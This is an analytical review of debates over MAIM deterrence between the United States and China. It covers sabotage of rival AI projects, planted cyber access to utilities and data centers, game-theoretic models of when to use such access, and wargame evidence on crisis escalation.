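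These effects are real, but they would slow and steer a race rather than prevent one. Hendrycks and Khoja add that they do not believe a country would race at all costs if it expected such a response. That is a guess, because no one has yet seen leaders in this position.

A better answer to Rehman and colleagues would be to make halting more attractive. A country that halts is worse off if its rival races ahead, but much better off if both stop. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that if China were frightened enough to sabotage American AI, it would probably also accept limits on its own AI in return for an American slowdown. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) Such a bargain could raise R in the example from 10 back to 40, so the same threat would work again.

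The threat of sabotage is therefore most likely to restrain a race when it comes with an offer. Hendrycks and Khoja partly agree, since they call deterrence a path toward cooperation and want it to lead to inspections. Their critics doubt that threats will persuade anyone to accept inspections.

### Seeing how far a rival has got

A government that threatens sabotage has to know when to carry it out. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (Jason Ross Arnold, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that governments will often get this wrong. They can count a rival's chips and data centers, but progress also comes from better algorithms and more efficient use of data, which are harder to see. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which had cost much less to develop than leading American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations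 said it had surprised them.

Arnold worries about mistakes in both directions. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service, conclude that it was racing to superintelligence, and sabotage it needlessly. Or American spies might miss a new model design, and Washington would do nothing until it was too late. A rival could also make such mistakes more likely by spreading false information about its progress.

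Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these difficulties come with any race to superintelligence. Governments that can't see what their rivals are doing will be tempted to attack early whether or not anyone has proposed MAIM, and MAIM at least adds inspections and regular talks. They also think that in most projections a recursion takes months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave rivals time to react.

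MAIM did not create the problem, but a policy of attacking in time depends more heavily on good intelligence than a policy of waiting does. Abecassis also argues that the plan is circular, because governments are supposed to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but without inspections they can't tell when to make the threat. They could avoid this by threatening something unrelated to AI until the rival allowed inspections, which Abecassis compares to blackmail and calls apparently unprecedented.

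Pre-positioned access might help a government judge when it has a reason to sabotage a rival's AI project, because an intruder can use the same foothold for spying and for sabotage. How much it would help depends on where the foothold is. An intruder in an AI company's research network might learn that AI systems had begun to design their successors. Access to the local utility would show how much electricity the data center was drawing, which might suggest a large training run but would reveal almost nothing about what the company was training. The utility is probably the easier place to stay hidden, so a government could be able to cut the power without knowing when it had a reason to.

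### Red lines and credible threats

During the Cold War, each superpower knew what would trigger nuclear retaliation and could see missiles coming. Wildeford and Delaney say that AI has no equivalent of a missile launch. A country can add chips and automate a little more of its research each month without any single step looking serious enough to justify an attack, which strategists call salami slicing.

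Abecassis adds that even developers can't predict exactly what their next model will be able to do. A model built to write better software will probably also be better at AI research, even if no one intended it. Developers can also make a finished model much more capable by giving it new tools. A red line around dangerous abilities would therefore have to cover most advanced AI.

In a comment under Wildeford and Delaney's essay, one of MAIM's proponents gives thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research as an example of a red line. Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can also work without a precise line. They note that American generals have threatened nuclear retaliation for a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure, without saying how destructive it would have to be. No one has taken down the American power grid with a cyberattack, which they take as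 a sign that vague threats can work.

Even if the vague threat prevented a blackout, it did not stop China's Volt Typhoon hackers from getting into American power companies and staying there. And while a blackout is obvious once it happens, a company could shift from AI that assists researchers to AI that replaces them without anyone outside noticing.

Wildeford and Delaney cite the same American nuclear policy as an argument against MAIM. The first Trump administration's 2018 nuclear posture review said that the United States might respond to a very damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China would have to consider that before sabotaging an American AI project. If such warnings protect the power grid, as Hendrycks and Khoja believe, they should also give data centers some protection. Sabotage mild enough not to risk retaliation would probably be too mild to stop the project.

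The attacks might also fail. Mazarr, one of the three RAND critics, writes in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Cyberattacks have limits too. Abecassis cites an estimate that Stuxnet affected only about 11 percent of the Iranian centrifuges it could have hit. AI companies use different equipment at different sites, and their staff could cut the power to stop an attack from spreading.

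Against this, Hendrycks and Khoja point out that the most advanced AI needs huge, hot data centers that are hard to put underground. They also describe security at most AI labs as lax, and think powerful countries could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. These arguments make disruption quite plausible, but they are less convincing as evidence that a hidden foothold could cause it, since blocking the supply of chips requires no foothold.

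### Preemption and retaliation

Many early critics argue that MAIM lacks the features that made MAD work. Wildeford and Delaney list seven, including the ability to identify an attacker and to strike back after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this is the wrong test, because MAD relies on retaliation after an attack, while MAIM relies on preemption, in which a country disrupts a dangerous project before it is finished. The saboteur therefore does not need weapons that could survive an attack. The victim does not even need to know who was responsible, because the sabotage ruins the project either way.

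This answers part of the criticism, because fear of sabotage could make a company cautious even if it didn't know which country might carry it out. But a saboteur can't easily make a demand while staying anonymous. A company whose cooling failed might blame a faulty controller, repair it and continue. Sabotage works as a warning only if the company can recognize it as one, and then the saboteur has to worry about retaliation again.

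Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American efforts to preempt Iran's nuclear program. Iran has no nuclear weapons, so the United States could act against it with much less fear of retaliation, but the leading AI countries are both nuclear powers. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, find it hard to imagine either of them going to war over an activity that looks harmless. They make an exception if one side could see that the other's AI was improving explosively. That side might then risk nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis.

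*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the contrast with nuclear deterrence mathematically. Let π be the chance that a nuclear first strike disarms the enemy, and D the destruction the attacker suffers if it doesn't. Leaving aside the cost of the strike itself, attacking makes sense only if the prize is worth more than

(1 − π)D / π

If a failed strike would bring a loss of 100 and the strike has a one-in-ten chance of working, the prize for success must be worth more than 900 to justify striking. If the chance is one in a hundred, the prize must be worth more than 9,900. A country that can reliably retaliate makes a strike against it very unlikely to work, so its rival is safer waiting.

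In the same model's race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most cognitive tasks, waiting is unsafe because the winner dominates the loser completely, and both suffer if the winner loses control of its AI. Each side therefore has a reason to move first. This result assumes total domination, which Wildeford and Delaney doubt. They think a country that fell behind could steal the leading AI model, or could protect its nuclear weapons well enough to remain safe. If they are right, both racing and sabotage are less tempting.

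Mazarr disagrees with MAIM's proponents about the lesson of the Cold War. He thinks peace lasted because neither side could win by striking first, whereas MAIM would keep each side constantly prepared to strike first. He repeats a warning from Rehman and colleagues that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

### Delaney's estimate and the evidence from late 2026

Delaney, who co-wrote the critique with Wildeford, later divided the argument into three premises and estimated the probability of each, assuming the previous ones held:

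- China will expect an American superintelligence to strip it of nearly all its power (70 percent).
- It will respond with sabotage or attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (60 percent).
- The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (60 percent).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25 percent. Delaney describes this as the chance that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more. But his second premise, as he defines it, already includes that delay, so the chance of a delay should be 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent. The 25 percent is better read as the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives up the race. On these estimates, which are one researcher's judgments, sabotage could easily happen without achieving its purpose.

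American leaders at least talk as if winning would be worth a great deal, which is some evidence that governments believe the first premise. Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump, who declared in September 2026, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", and insisted that the United States was leading China and would continue to do so. They also note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to build AGI.

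China seems less alarmed. Rendall and colleagues conclude that it does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. Mazarr writes that, in most accounts, Chinese experts see a gradual competition in which using AI matters as much as having the best model. These are outsiders' readings of a secretive government, so its leaders' real views could differ.

This combination weakens MAIM. American leaders become harder to stop as they grow more confident of winning. In the decision rule, suppose they valued success at 300 and still valued halting at 40. Sabotage with a 90 percent chance of destroying 90 percent of the project would carry an expected loss of 247.5, but halting would now mean giving up 260, so they would go ahead. China has little reason to risk a war by attacking American data centers if it does not expect to be dominated, though American talk of winning could convince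 Beijing that the danger is real.

AI has also moved closer to the red line that MAIM's proponents suggest. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents, which write and test software with little supervision, now play a crucial role in building new AI. They think this may be an early stage of AI speeding up its own improvement. Hendrycks and Khoja draw their line at fully autonomous research, as distinct from AI helping human researchers. As AI takes over more of the work, outsiders will find it harder to tell when a company's human researchers no longer matter to the research. So far the industry has approached the line gradually, as Wildeford and Delaney predicted, and no government has publicly threatened sabotage in response.

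Rendall and colleagues also suspect that many policymakers still regard superintelligence as science fiction. That makes them less likely to start a war over it, but it also means a threat to stop it may not seem serious. This attitude could change quickly. In exercises described in the RAND report *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants who thought the first country to build AGI would gain an advantage wanted a more aggressive American response. To act in time, they would have had to bypass the government's normal procedures.

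For now, hidden access to power or cooling probably would not restrain a government that seriously wanted superintelligence. It could slow the project, and it might make leaders more willing to negotiate if they already doubted they could win.

### Whether to leave data centers vulnerable

MAIM works only if AI projects remain easy to disrupt. Its proponents therefore advise against hardening data centers (protecting them so well that sabotage would fail) when rivals could see this as a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that a country that hardens its project and refuses to negotiate shows that it intends to dominate others.

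In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) identify a danger that supports this advice. If AI projects became resistant to cyberattack and covert sabotage, a frightened rival could threaten only missile strikes. It might strike a data center where it wrongly believed the most advanced AI was being trained. Leaving the project open to cyberattack would give the rival a less dangerous option. They are uncertain about MAIM overall because an unrestrained race could also lead to nuclear war, and they can't tell which risk is greater.

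Two RAND proposals recommend nearly the opposite. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. The strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course the technology takes, rather than to win the race or slow it, and it draws on the developments that made the nuclear rivalry more stable. Mueller had been one of MAIM's first critics.

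Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would gather better intelligence on Chinese AI and keep investing to avoid falling far behind. Above all, it would disperse and conceal parts of its AI infrastructure, harden the rest, and keep spare capacity so that no attack could cripple it. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so he sees no single moment when a rival would have to attack or submit.

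The two camps disagree partly because they want different things. In the decision rule, resilience makes sabotage less likely to work and lets the project keep more of its value. It could move a government from the table's third case, where it halts, to the first, where it goes ahead. MAIM's proponents would see that as a failure of deterrence, but Frelinger and Mueller would not, since they aren't trying to restrict AI progress. Someone who thinks superintelligence itself is the main danger has more reason to favor MAIM than someone who mainly fears a war.

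Each approach also leads to different expectations if rivals already have hidden access to each other's AI infrastructure:

| | MAIM | Resilience |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of the access | Restrains a race if leaders suspect it is there | Matters less as spare sites and protection improve |
| Response to finding it | Avoid hardening that looks like a bid for dominance | Remove it and strengthen the site |
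| Main danger | A rival becomes immune to sabotage and races ahead | A rival attacks before the protection is ready |

The only real case offers a little evidence against the fear that better security would alarm a rival. After 2023, American utilities removed the Chinese hacking group Volt Typhoon from networks where they found it, and there is no public sign that Beijing saw this as a provocation. But removing hackers from a water utility threatens China much less than sealing off a project that might produce superintelligence would.

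Ordinary crime is also a reason to harden data centers. Stolen passwords that would let a foreign government shut down a site could also let a thief copy the model or a criminal demand a ransom. Companies can't easily keep those people out while leaving a way in for a rival state. Delaney accepts this risk when listing what someone who preferred MAIM might recommend. The list includes not aiming for the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can watch AI projects and disrupt them without missiles, and building data centers in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people.

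Security specialists, however, want AI assets better protected. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 experts and leaders from industry, government and civil society. The group's top ten priorities included a national strategy to deter the theft or sabotage of AI assets, and hardware that protects model weights. Employees of a company that sells AI security services helped write the paper, though RAND had independent reviewers check it for bias. If governments and companies follow this advice, they will harden their data centers for ordinary security reasons, and a rival that treated hardening as proof of hostile plans would often be wrong.

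Mazarr's proposals for resilience include a promise not to attack, which would be hard to believe from a government whose hackers might still be inside the other side's data centers. Mazarr admits that promises alone would not be enough. Spare capacity and backup power are more dependable because they work whether or not the other side is honest. But they take time and money to build, and Hendrycks and Khoja expect a country that builds them to lose ground in the race.

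*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) explores how a country could make its restraint believable by building in a mechanism that automatically disables valuable assets if it breaks an agreement. For example, the mechanism could cut power to its important military data centers. Unlike a hidden foothold, this switch would still work after the other side learned about it. The country might secretly train new AI without the mechanism, so under the proposal, the discovery of such a system would also trigger the switch. Someone would still have to detect the new AI, and each government would have to trust that a rival's hackers could not set off the switch.

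## Whether planted access makes a crisis more dangerous

International relations scholars define a crisis as a confrontation in which something of great national importance is at stake, leaders feel short of time, and war has become much more likely. Fischerkeller (2021), in *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?*, stresses that a crisis differs from both war and the daily rivalry in which states usually hack one another.

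In a crisis, access that had sat unused for years could help start a war in three ways:

- The holder might use it for fear of losing it.
- The victim might find it and conclude that an attack had begun.
- Leaders might mistake an ordinary breakdown for sabotage.

### Why a search can hasten an attack

A government with a way into a rival's power grid has to decide when to use it. If it waits, the rival may find the access and close it. If it acts now, it will probably reveal the access and be unable to use it on a more important occasion. *Timing of cyber conflict* (Axelrod and Iliev, 2014) models this choice mathematically.

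The model divides time into periods, such as years. In each period the holder learns the stakes, *s*, meaning what it would gain by using the access now. It doesn't know what the stakes will be later, only how likely each level is. Four other quantities matter:

- P, persistence, is the probability that the access will still work next period if the holder leaves it alone.
- S, stealth, is the probability that it will still work next period if the holder uses it now.
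- w, the discount factor, is what a gain of 1 in the next period is worth today.
- V is the value of having the access, if the holder always chooses well.

Using the access now is worth s + wSV, which is the immediate gain plus the chance of being able to use it again. Waiting is worth wPV. The holder therefore does better by acting once the stakes reach the threshold

T = wV(P − S)

V depends in turn on T, so the two have to be solved together. Suppose the stakes are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The holder then acts in a share 1 − T of all periods and gains (1 + T)/2 on average when it does, so

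V = (1 − T)[(1 + T)/2 + wSV] + T·wPV

Combining the two equations gives T = a − √(a² − 1), where a = (1 − wS) / (w(P − S)).

If w is 0.9, S is 0.2, and the access has a 0.9 chance (P) of surviving each period unused, the threshold T is about 0.47, and the holder would act in 53 percent of periods. If the rival then starts looking for intruders and P falls to 0.5, T drops to about 0.17, and the holder would act in 83 percent of periods. A dispute with stakes of 0.3 would now lead to an attack, though it would not have before the search, so a search meant to prevent an attack can hasten one.

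The same reasoning explains why a state might leave its access alone for years. Some of Volt Typhoon's footholds lasted at least five years. A foothold would last that long 59 percent of the time if persistence (P) were 0.9 a year, but only 3 percent of the time if it were 0.5. A blackout would set off a search at once, so stealth (S) is low. High persistence and low stealth both favor waiting. Waiting also makes more sense if a few rare events matter far more than all the others, as Axelrod and Iliev think is true of international politics.

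Axelrod and Iliev give an example of a state that did not wait for higher stakes before using its leverage. In September 2010, Japan detained the captain of a Chinese trawler that had collided with a Japanese patrol ship. China, which controlled 97 percent of the world's rare earth exports, stopped selling them, and Japan freed the captain within three days. But Japan, the United States and others then invested in mines and plants elsewhere. In the model's terms, China used a resource with high persistence and low stealth on a minor dispute. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders that an attacker's restraint when little is at stake is poor evidence of how it will behave when a lot is.

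### How far the model can be trusted

Paulson and Griffin, in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, object that Axelrod and Iliev's model leaves out what the attacker might lose. They also point out that the stakes in one period depend on those in the last, while the model draws them independently. A crisis is a series of very short intervals, and Axelrod and Iliev concede that this second simplification fits such intervals poorly.

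If the holder loses an amount L to retaliation every time it uses the access, the threshold becomes L + wV(P − S), and V is lower because the access is worth less. The table shows the result when L is 0.5. It also shows what happens if the search makes the access harder to reuse as well as harder to keep.

| Assumption | T before the search (P = 0.9) | T during the search (P = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
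| Basic model | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| The search also halves S, to 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.21 |
| Each use costs the holder 0.5 | 0.68 | 0.55 |

Fear of retaliation makes the holder more patient and cuts the search's effect on the threshold by more than half, though the effect is still in the same direction.

The result also holds when stakes build on one another. Suppose a government could gain 0.4 by causing a blackout today. It sees an even chance of war next week, when the blackout would be worth 1. If the crisis passes instead, the access will be worth nothing. Waiting is therefore worth 0.5 × P, where P is the chance that the access still works next week. That is 0.45 if the access is safe (P = 0.9), so the government waits, but only 0.25 if the rival is searching for it (P = 0.5), so the government causes the blackout now.

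Paulson and Griffin's model gives a different result when gains and losses stay constant or shrink steadily over time. The best policy is then to attack immediately if the gains outweigh the losses and never to attack otherwise, whatever the value of P. A search therefore hastens an attack only if the holder was waiting for a better moment. A government that expects retaliation to outweigh any gain isn't waiting for one, so a search gives it no reason to attack sooner.

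The pressure is also weaker than it is for a country whose missiles stand on open launch pads, because that country could lose its only means of defending itself. A government that loses access to a foreign utility loses an option, and it can try to break in again.

The holder acts on its own estimate of P. A search it doesn't notice won't change that estimate until its logins stop working, so defenders have some reason to search quietly and close everything they find at the same time. If they close eight of ten footholds one after another, the holder has days or weeks to decide what to do with the last two.

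Backup power avoids this difficulty because it lowers the stakes without changing P. In the last row of the table, generators that halved the harm from every attack would limit the holder's gain to 0.5, which is no more than it would lose from retaliation. The holder would then have no reason to attack at any time.

AI that finds software flaws will probably shorten the life of some access in peacetime too. Axelrod and Iliev predicted that the growing market for zero-days would have such an effect. The more people look for flaws, the sooner someone else finds the one an attacker is saving, so the attacker should use it earlier and for lower stakes. Access gained with stolen passwords is less affected.

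### What players did with access in wargames

The model describes what a calculating government would do. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) provides the best evidence on how people behave. It reports the results of the same wargame played by 115 teams, with 580 players in total.

Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a fictional country with nuclear weapons. In the first scenario, a neighbor of equal strength stirred up an uprising in a disputed region and sent in security forces. In the second, the neighbor invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. Teams chose from 16 possible actions and wrote a plan for each scenario.

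The researchers randomly varied what teams knew about hacking. Some learned that they had access to the neighbor's nuclear command system and could probably stop a launch, though nobody knew how long the access would last. Others learned that the neighbor had the same access to their system. A third group learned both, and a fourth learned neither.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert, first scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
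|---|---|---|
| Had access only | 41% | 21% |
| Had access and was vulnerable | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0 |
| Neither | 28% | 0 |

Access to the enemy's systems made teams bolder. Among teams with access and no weakness of their own, 45 percent used that access in the first scenario and 82 percent in the second. Schneider and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Players treated their access as dependable, and some combined it with air strikes or special forces raids to disarm the enemy.

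Among players whose teams had only the vulnerability, 60 percent in the first scenario and 48 percent in the second said it had made them more restrained with nuclear weapons. Some doubted that their own weapons would work. No team cited fear of hacking in its written plan as a reason for using nuclear weapons.

But some vulnerable teams protected themselves in dangerous ways, giving lower-ranking commanders the authority to launch or handing the decision to an automated system. One team, which had access of its own, told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if the neighbor successfully attacked the command system. With such orders in place, a computer failure that resembled an attack could start a nuclear war.

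These results give more support to the fear that the holder of access will act rashly than to the fear that a frightened victim will, but they are not estimates of how often either would happen. Teams had no live opponent, so a move could not provoke a countermove. The 115 teams were split into four groups, so the 21 percent and 11 percent represent roughly six and three teams. Only about 16 percent of players had nuclear expertise. Schneider and colleagues also made the access far more powerful than they think likely in reality. It threatened nuclear weapons, not electricity, and access to a water utility would give a cabinet much less reason for overconfidence.

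Players were more cautious in six earlier crisis games at the US Naval War College, which Fischerkeller summarizes. Groups of 150 to 200 American officials and experts played these games between 2011 and 2016. In five of the six, players launched cyberattacks only after they had begun conventional ones, and many said they feared that hacking could lead to nuclear war. One said, "this is cyber—it's different psychologically". Teams in the later game may have played more boldly because they had a specific tool and were told it would probably work.

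### When the victim finds the access

The FBI's call about foreign hackers at Littleton led to a cleanup. If the call had come while Chinese ships were surrounding Taiwan, officials in Washington would have wanted to know whether the hackers were about to cut the power.

Governments are more likely to find intruders during a crisis because they search harder then. If security teams search three times as many networks as usual, they may find three times as many intruders, most of whom have been there for years. A leader who sees only the rising count could mistake it for a wave of new break-ins and the first stage of an attack.

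Evidence inside the network may not show whether an intruder is preparing an attack. Danielle Jablanski notes in *Assumptions and hypotheticals*, a collection of expert views (Gambrill and Schroeder 2022), that often only the intruder's intent separates reconnaissance from an attack. Dates can sometimes help investigators. Login records that show an account in use since 2021 suggest old access, while a sudden burst of activity at many utilities suggests preparation. But Volt Typhoon deletes log entries, and such an investigation takes longer than an afternoon.

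CSIS's *Red Kraken* describes an exercise on this problem, held on July 21, 2026. Members of two US House committees played the American government, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played Beijing. In the scenario, set in the summer of 2027, China's navy had in effect quarantined Taiwan. American intelligence had detected preparations for a cyberattack, but no attack had occurred, a situation real leaders might face.

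It is also hard to know who is responsible for an attack. *Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a RAND exercise, run four times, in which participants played the senior officials who advise the president. They needed analysis mainly to work out who was behind a cyberattack, and they had to advise on a response before they knew.

A victim that does fear an attack has several options, some of them dangerous. It could disconnect the affected systems from the internet, which would show the intruder that it has little time left to use its access. It could attack first, using its own access to the other side's grid. Or it could quietly prepare generators and repair crews, which is the safest choice if it has them.

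Planted access makes a crisis more dangerous when civilian and military systems overlap. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* (Schneider 2026) reviews James Acton's work on how wars between nuclear powers could escalate by mistake. Acton worries about equipment that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. An attacker may hit it to win a conventional fight, and the victim may believe that its nuclear forces are the target. A commercial data center that also processed military intelligence would raise a similar problem. A foreign government might have broken in to slow a company's AI training, but the victim's generals could think that it meant to cut off their intelligence.

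However, the vulnerable teams in the 2023 wargame mostly became more careful. A victim that doubts its systems has a reason to avoid a war it might have to fight without them. That restraint could weaken if the victim found the intruders and believed they would act within hours. The wargame did not test this, because its vulnerable teams knew of the weakness only from an intelligence report and did not know how to fix it.

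### When an accident looks like sabotage

Between November 11 and 17, 2026, outages hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration caused the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies said they had no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack (Associated Press, *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...*, 2026).

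The United States was not in a military crisis that week, and officials had time to investigate. If the same outages had happened during a blockade of Taiwan, sabotage would have been an obvious explanation, because China was known to have had access to American infrastructure.

The same outages can be much more likely to be an attack in a crisis than in a calm week. Suppose, for illustration, that accidents cause a cluster of outages like this in 2 percent of weeks, and that the chance of an attack with the same effect is 0.1 percent in a calm week and 5 percent in a crisis week. If the outages occur in a calm week, the probability that they are an attack is about 0.1 / 2.1, or 5 percent. In a crisis week, it is about 5 / 7, or 71 percent.

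Even a leader who reasons this way could overestimate the danger, because crises also make accidents more common. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. A government that feared an attack would order more hurried patching. If that doubled the rate of accidents to 4 percent of weeks, the probability that an outage was an attack would be 5 / 9, or 56 percent. A leader who didn't account for the patching would still put it at 71 percent.

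Data centers and the grid already have accidents that would be alarming during a crisis. In July 2026, a Google server room in the Netherlands overheated, and the grid in Northern Virginia suddenly lost data center load. Either event would have looked much like sabotage to anyone who did not yet know the cause.

Fischerkeller argues that leaders are more likely to find an event suspicious in a crisis, even if they would normally treat it as an accident. He cites a study of the Dogger Bank affair of 1904, when Russian warships on their way to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats they mistook for Japanese torpedo boats. In Gambrill and Schroeder's collection, he applies the point to NATO. If a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine spilled over into a member state in normal times, that state's government might treat the damage as a costly accident. During a military crisis with Russia, it would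 be more inclined to call on its allies to defend it.

Real cyber operations can also have accidental effects. Fischerkeller lists three causes, drawn from work by Henry Farrell and Charles Glaser. The target may be too complex for the attacker to predict what will fail, malicious code may spread to connected systems, and physical damage may cascade. His example is an attack on a small local grid that turns out to be connected to a much larger one. A government that meant to switch off only one data center could black out a region, and its rival would not know that the wider blackout was an accident.

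Planted access makes innocent explanations for accidents harder to believe, even though it does not cause them. A government that has falsely denied for years that it was in the other side's networks will not be convincing when it truthfully says it did not cause an accident.

### Whether cyberattacks escalate at all

Many researchers think these dangers are exaggerated. According to Schneider, scholars of nuclear strategy mostly warn that hacking could make nuclear war more likely, but scholars who study actual cyber operations mostly find that these operations do not make crises more violent and sometimes calm them.

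The second group has a good deal of evidence, from catalogs of past incidents, studies of hacking during wars, wargames and surveys. Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen have contributed both incident data and wargame experiments. The explanations vary:

- Erica Lonergan (formerly Borghard) and Shawn Lonergan argue that cyber tools are hard to build and maintain, which makes them clumsy instruments for raising the pressure on a rival.
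- Jon Lindsay and Erik Gartzke point to the limited physical effects of most operations.
- Lindsay and Joseph Nye suggest that states hold back because their civilian and military systems depend on one another.

In Gambrill and Schroeder's collection, Erica Lonergan says that cyber operations could help end crises, because they involve no physical violence and their ambiguity gives both sides room to back down. A president under pressure to answer a provocation might order a hack instead of an air strike. The other side could then repair the damage, say nothing in public and let the matter drop.

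In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested how the public reacts to a hypothetical attack on an American power plant, varying whether it came by cyber, conventional or nuclear means. In Fischerkeller's account, people who could respond in kind were far more reluctant to escalate when the attack was a cyberattack. Schneider later argued that this is because hacking does not stir the same emotions as more visible uses of force.

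Fischerkeller sees the same experiment as a sign of danger. He thinks people hesitated because, like the Naval War College players, they see cyberattacks as different in kind and risky to use. If people hold back because they fear what hacking could lead to, they may take an enemy's blackout very seriously, but if they hold back because hacking doesn't anger them much, a blackout might pass without a violent response. The experiment measured how members of the public would respond to a story, and presidents with intelligence briefings and allies to reassure may respond differently.

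His main objection is that optimists rely on evidence from day-to-day competition, where states mostly avoid effects comparable to an armed attack. He accepts that cyber operations rarely escalate in those conditions, but in 2021 he could find no case of cyber operations during a military crisis between two nuclear-armed peers. The record of ordinary hacking therefore can't show how leaders would react when they already expected war.

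Fischerkeller also doubts that reversible attacks, such as a blackout the attacker could end at will, would help de-escalate a crisis. He relies on Schelling's idea that the advantage in a crisis goes to whoever leaves the opponent the last clear chance to avoid disaster. A state that chooses a mild, reversible attack shows that it can still back out, which may encourage the opponent to push harder. In the 2022 collection he adds that if Ukraine had eased off after Russian attacks that wiped its computers, Moscow would probably have become more aggressive.

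That theoretical argument is reasonable, but it has no more direct evidence than the optimists' argument does. Lonergan's case is strongest when a cyberattack replaces something worse, and a hidden foothold may give a leader that alternative. The case is weakest when the cyberattack begins a larger plan, as it did for the wargame teams that tried to disarm their neighbor. Most studies of past incidents examine how victims responded to an attack, so they reveal little about whether having access tempts its holder into a riskier strategy, though the 2023 wargame suggests that it can.

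Past cyber operations may also become a worse guide to future ones. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, identifies three characteristics that have kept most known cyber operations tactical, and expects AI to change all three, though not equally. If hackers can cause larger and more reliable effects, the finding that small effects provoked small responses will matter less.

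### When the target is an AI project close to a decisive lead

A rival that believes an AI project will soon produce superintelligence may think the project won't be worth attacking next year, whereas a power grid still will be. Once the project succeeds, access to its data center could be useless even if nobody had been looking for it, because the new system might find the intruders or its owner might no longer fear them.

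Axelrod and Iliev's model can represent this. Suppose there is an even chance that the project will succeed before the next period and make the access worthless. That halves P from 0.9 to 0.45 and S from 0.2 to 0.1. The threshold falls from 0.47 to 0.18, almost as far as it fell with the search for intruders. The stakes would probably also be higher than usual, giving the holder two reasons to act immediately.

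A government with planted access would act on its belief about how close a project is to completion, even if that belief is wrong. Critics of MAIM point out that outsiders can't easily judge this, so a government could rush to sabotage a project that was years from finishing.

A short blackout would usually be a poor way to stop an AI project, since it delays a training run by little more than the time the power is off. A government that understood this might hold back, but if it was frightened it might instead hit every site it could reach at once, because a small attack would use up the access without stopping the project. The victim would then see blackouts across the country and could reasonably think that a war had begun.

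Concentrating AI computing at a few sites makes sabotage more tempting. Schneider argues that networks with a few large hubs and few alternative paths invite deliberate attack, because the attacker can be confident of doing serious damage. Networks with many small nodes are harder to cripple, though their complexity makes accidents more likely. Schneider is writing about nuclear command systems, but the leading American AI companies also rely on a small number of very large sites. A rival that believed one campus held most of a crucial project would see unusual value in having access to that campus or its substation.

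The company running the project would also be quicker to suspect sabotage. Schneider considers attacks that undermine trust in data the most dangerous kind for nuclear escalation. Engineers who believed they were weeks from a breakthrough might wonder whether repeated odd results came from a faulty chip or a foreign intruder, and officials would have no independent way to tell.

Private companies also make some of the decisions that could prompt the holder to act. A security team might routinely reset every password before an important training run. A foreign government that lost its logins that day could conclude that the final stage had started. The company might not know about the crisis, or that anyone was watching the logins.

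Games about AI rivalry give some support to these fears. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) describes a game in which teams play governments such as the United States and China. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, and the game's developers have grown more worried about this over time. Disruptions to the chip supply in these games slowed AI without stopping it and made relations less stable. Sabotage of data centers would probably have similar effects. In RAND's Two Moonshots exercise, the players who wanted a more aggressive response also believed in a first-mover advantage, though Predd and colleagues report only six sessions.

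RAND's *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* reaches a similar result with game theory. It starts from a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would both grow fastest by cooperating, but each has a reason to sabotage the other, so the expected outcome is mutual sabotage. Adding either powerful new weapons from AI breakthroughs or the possibility of a preemptive strike makes the rivalry less stable. These results depend on the model's assumed payoffs. If falling behind in AI were less harmful than the model assumes, cooperation would be easier.

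In one set of randomized crisis games from 2023, however, CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* found that a rival's level of AI had no observable effect on players' strategies. Those games concerned AI as one part of military power, and a rival with better drones is less frightening than one about to build superintelligence. The finding still suggests that leaders may pay less attention to AI in a crisis than people who work on AI expect. If so, a government might never feel pressure to use its access before a deadline, because it would not believe the deadline was real.

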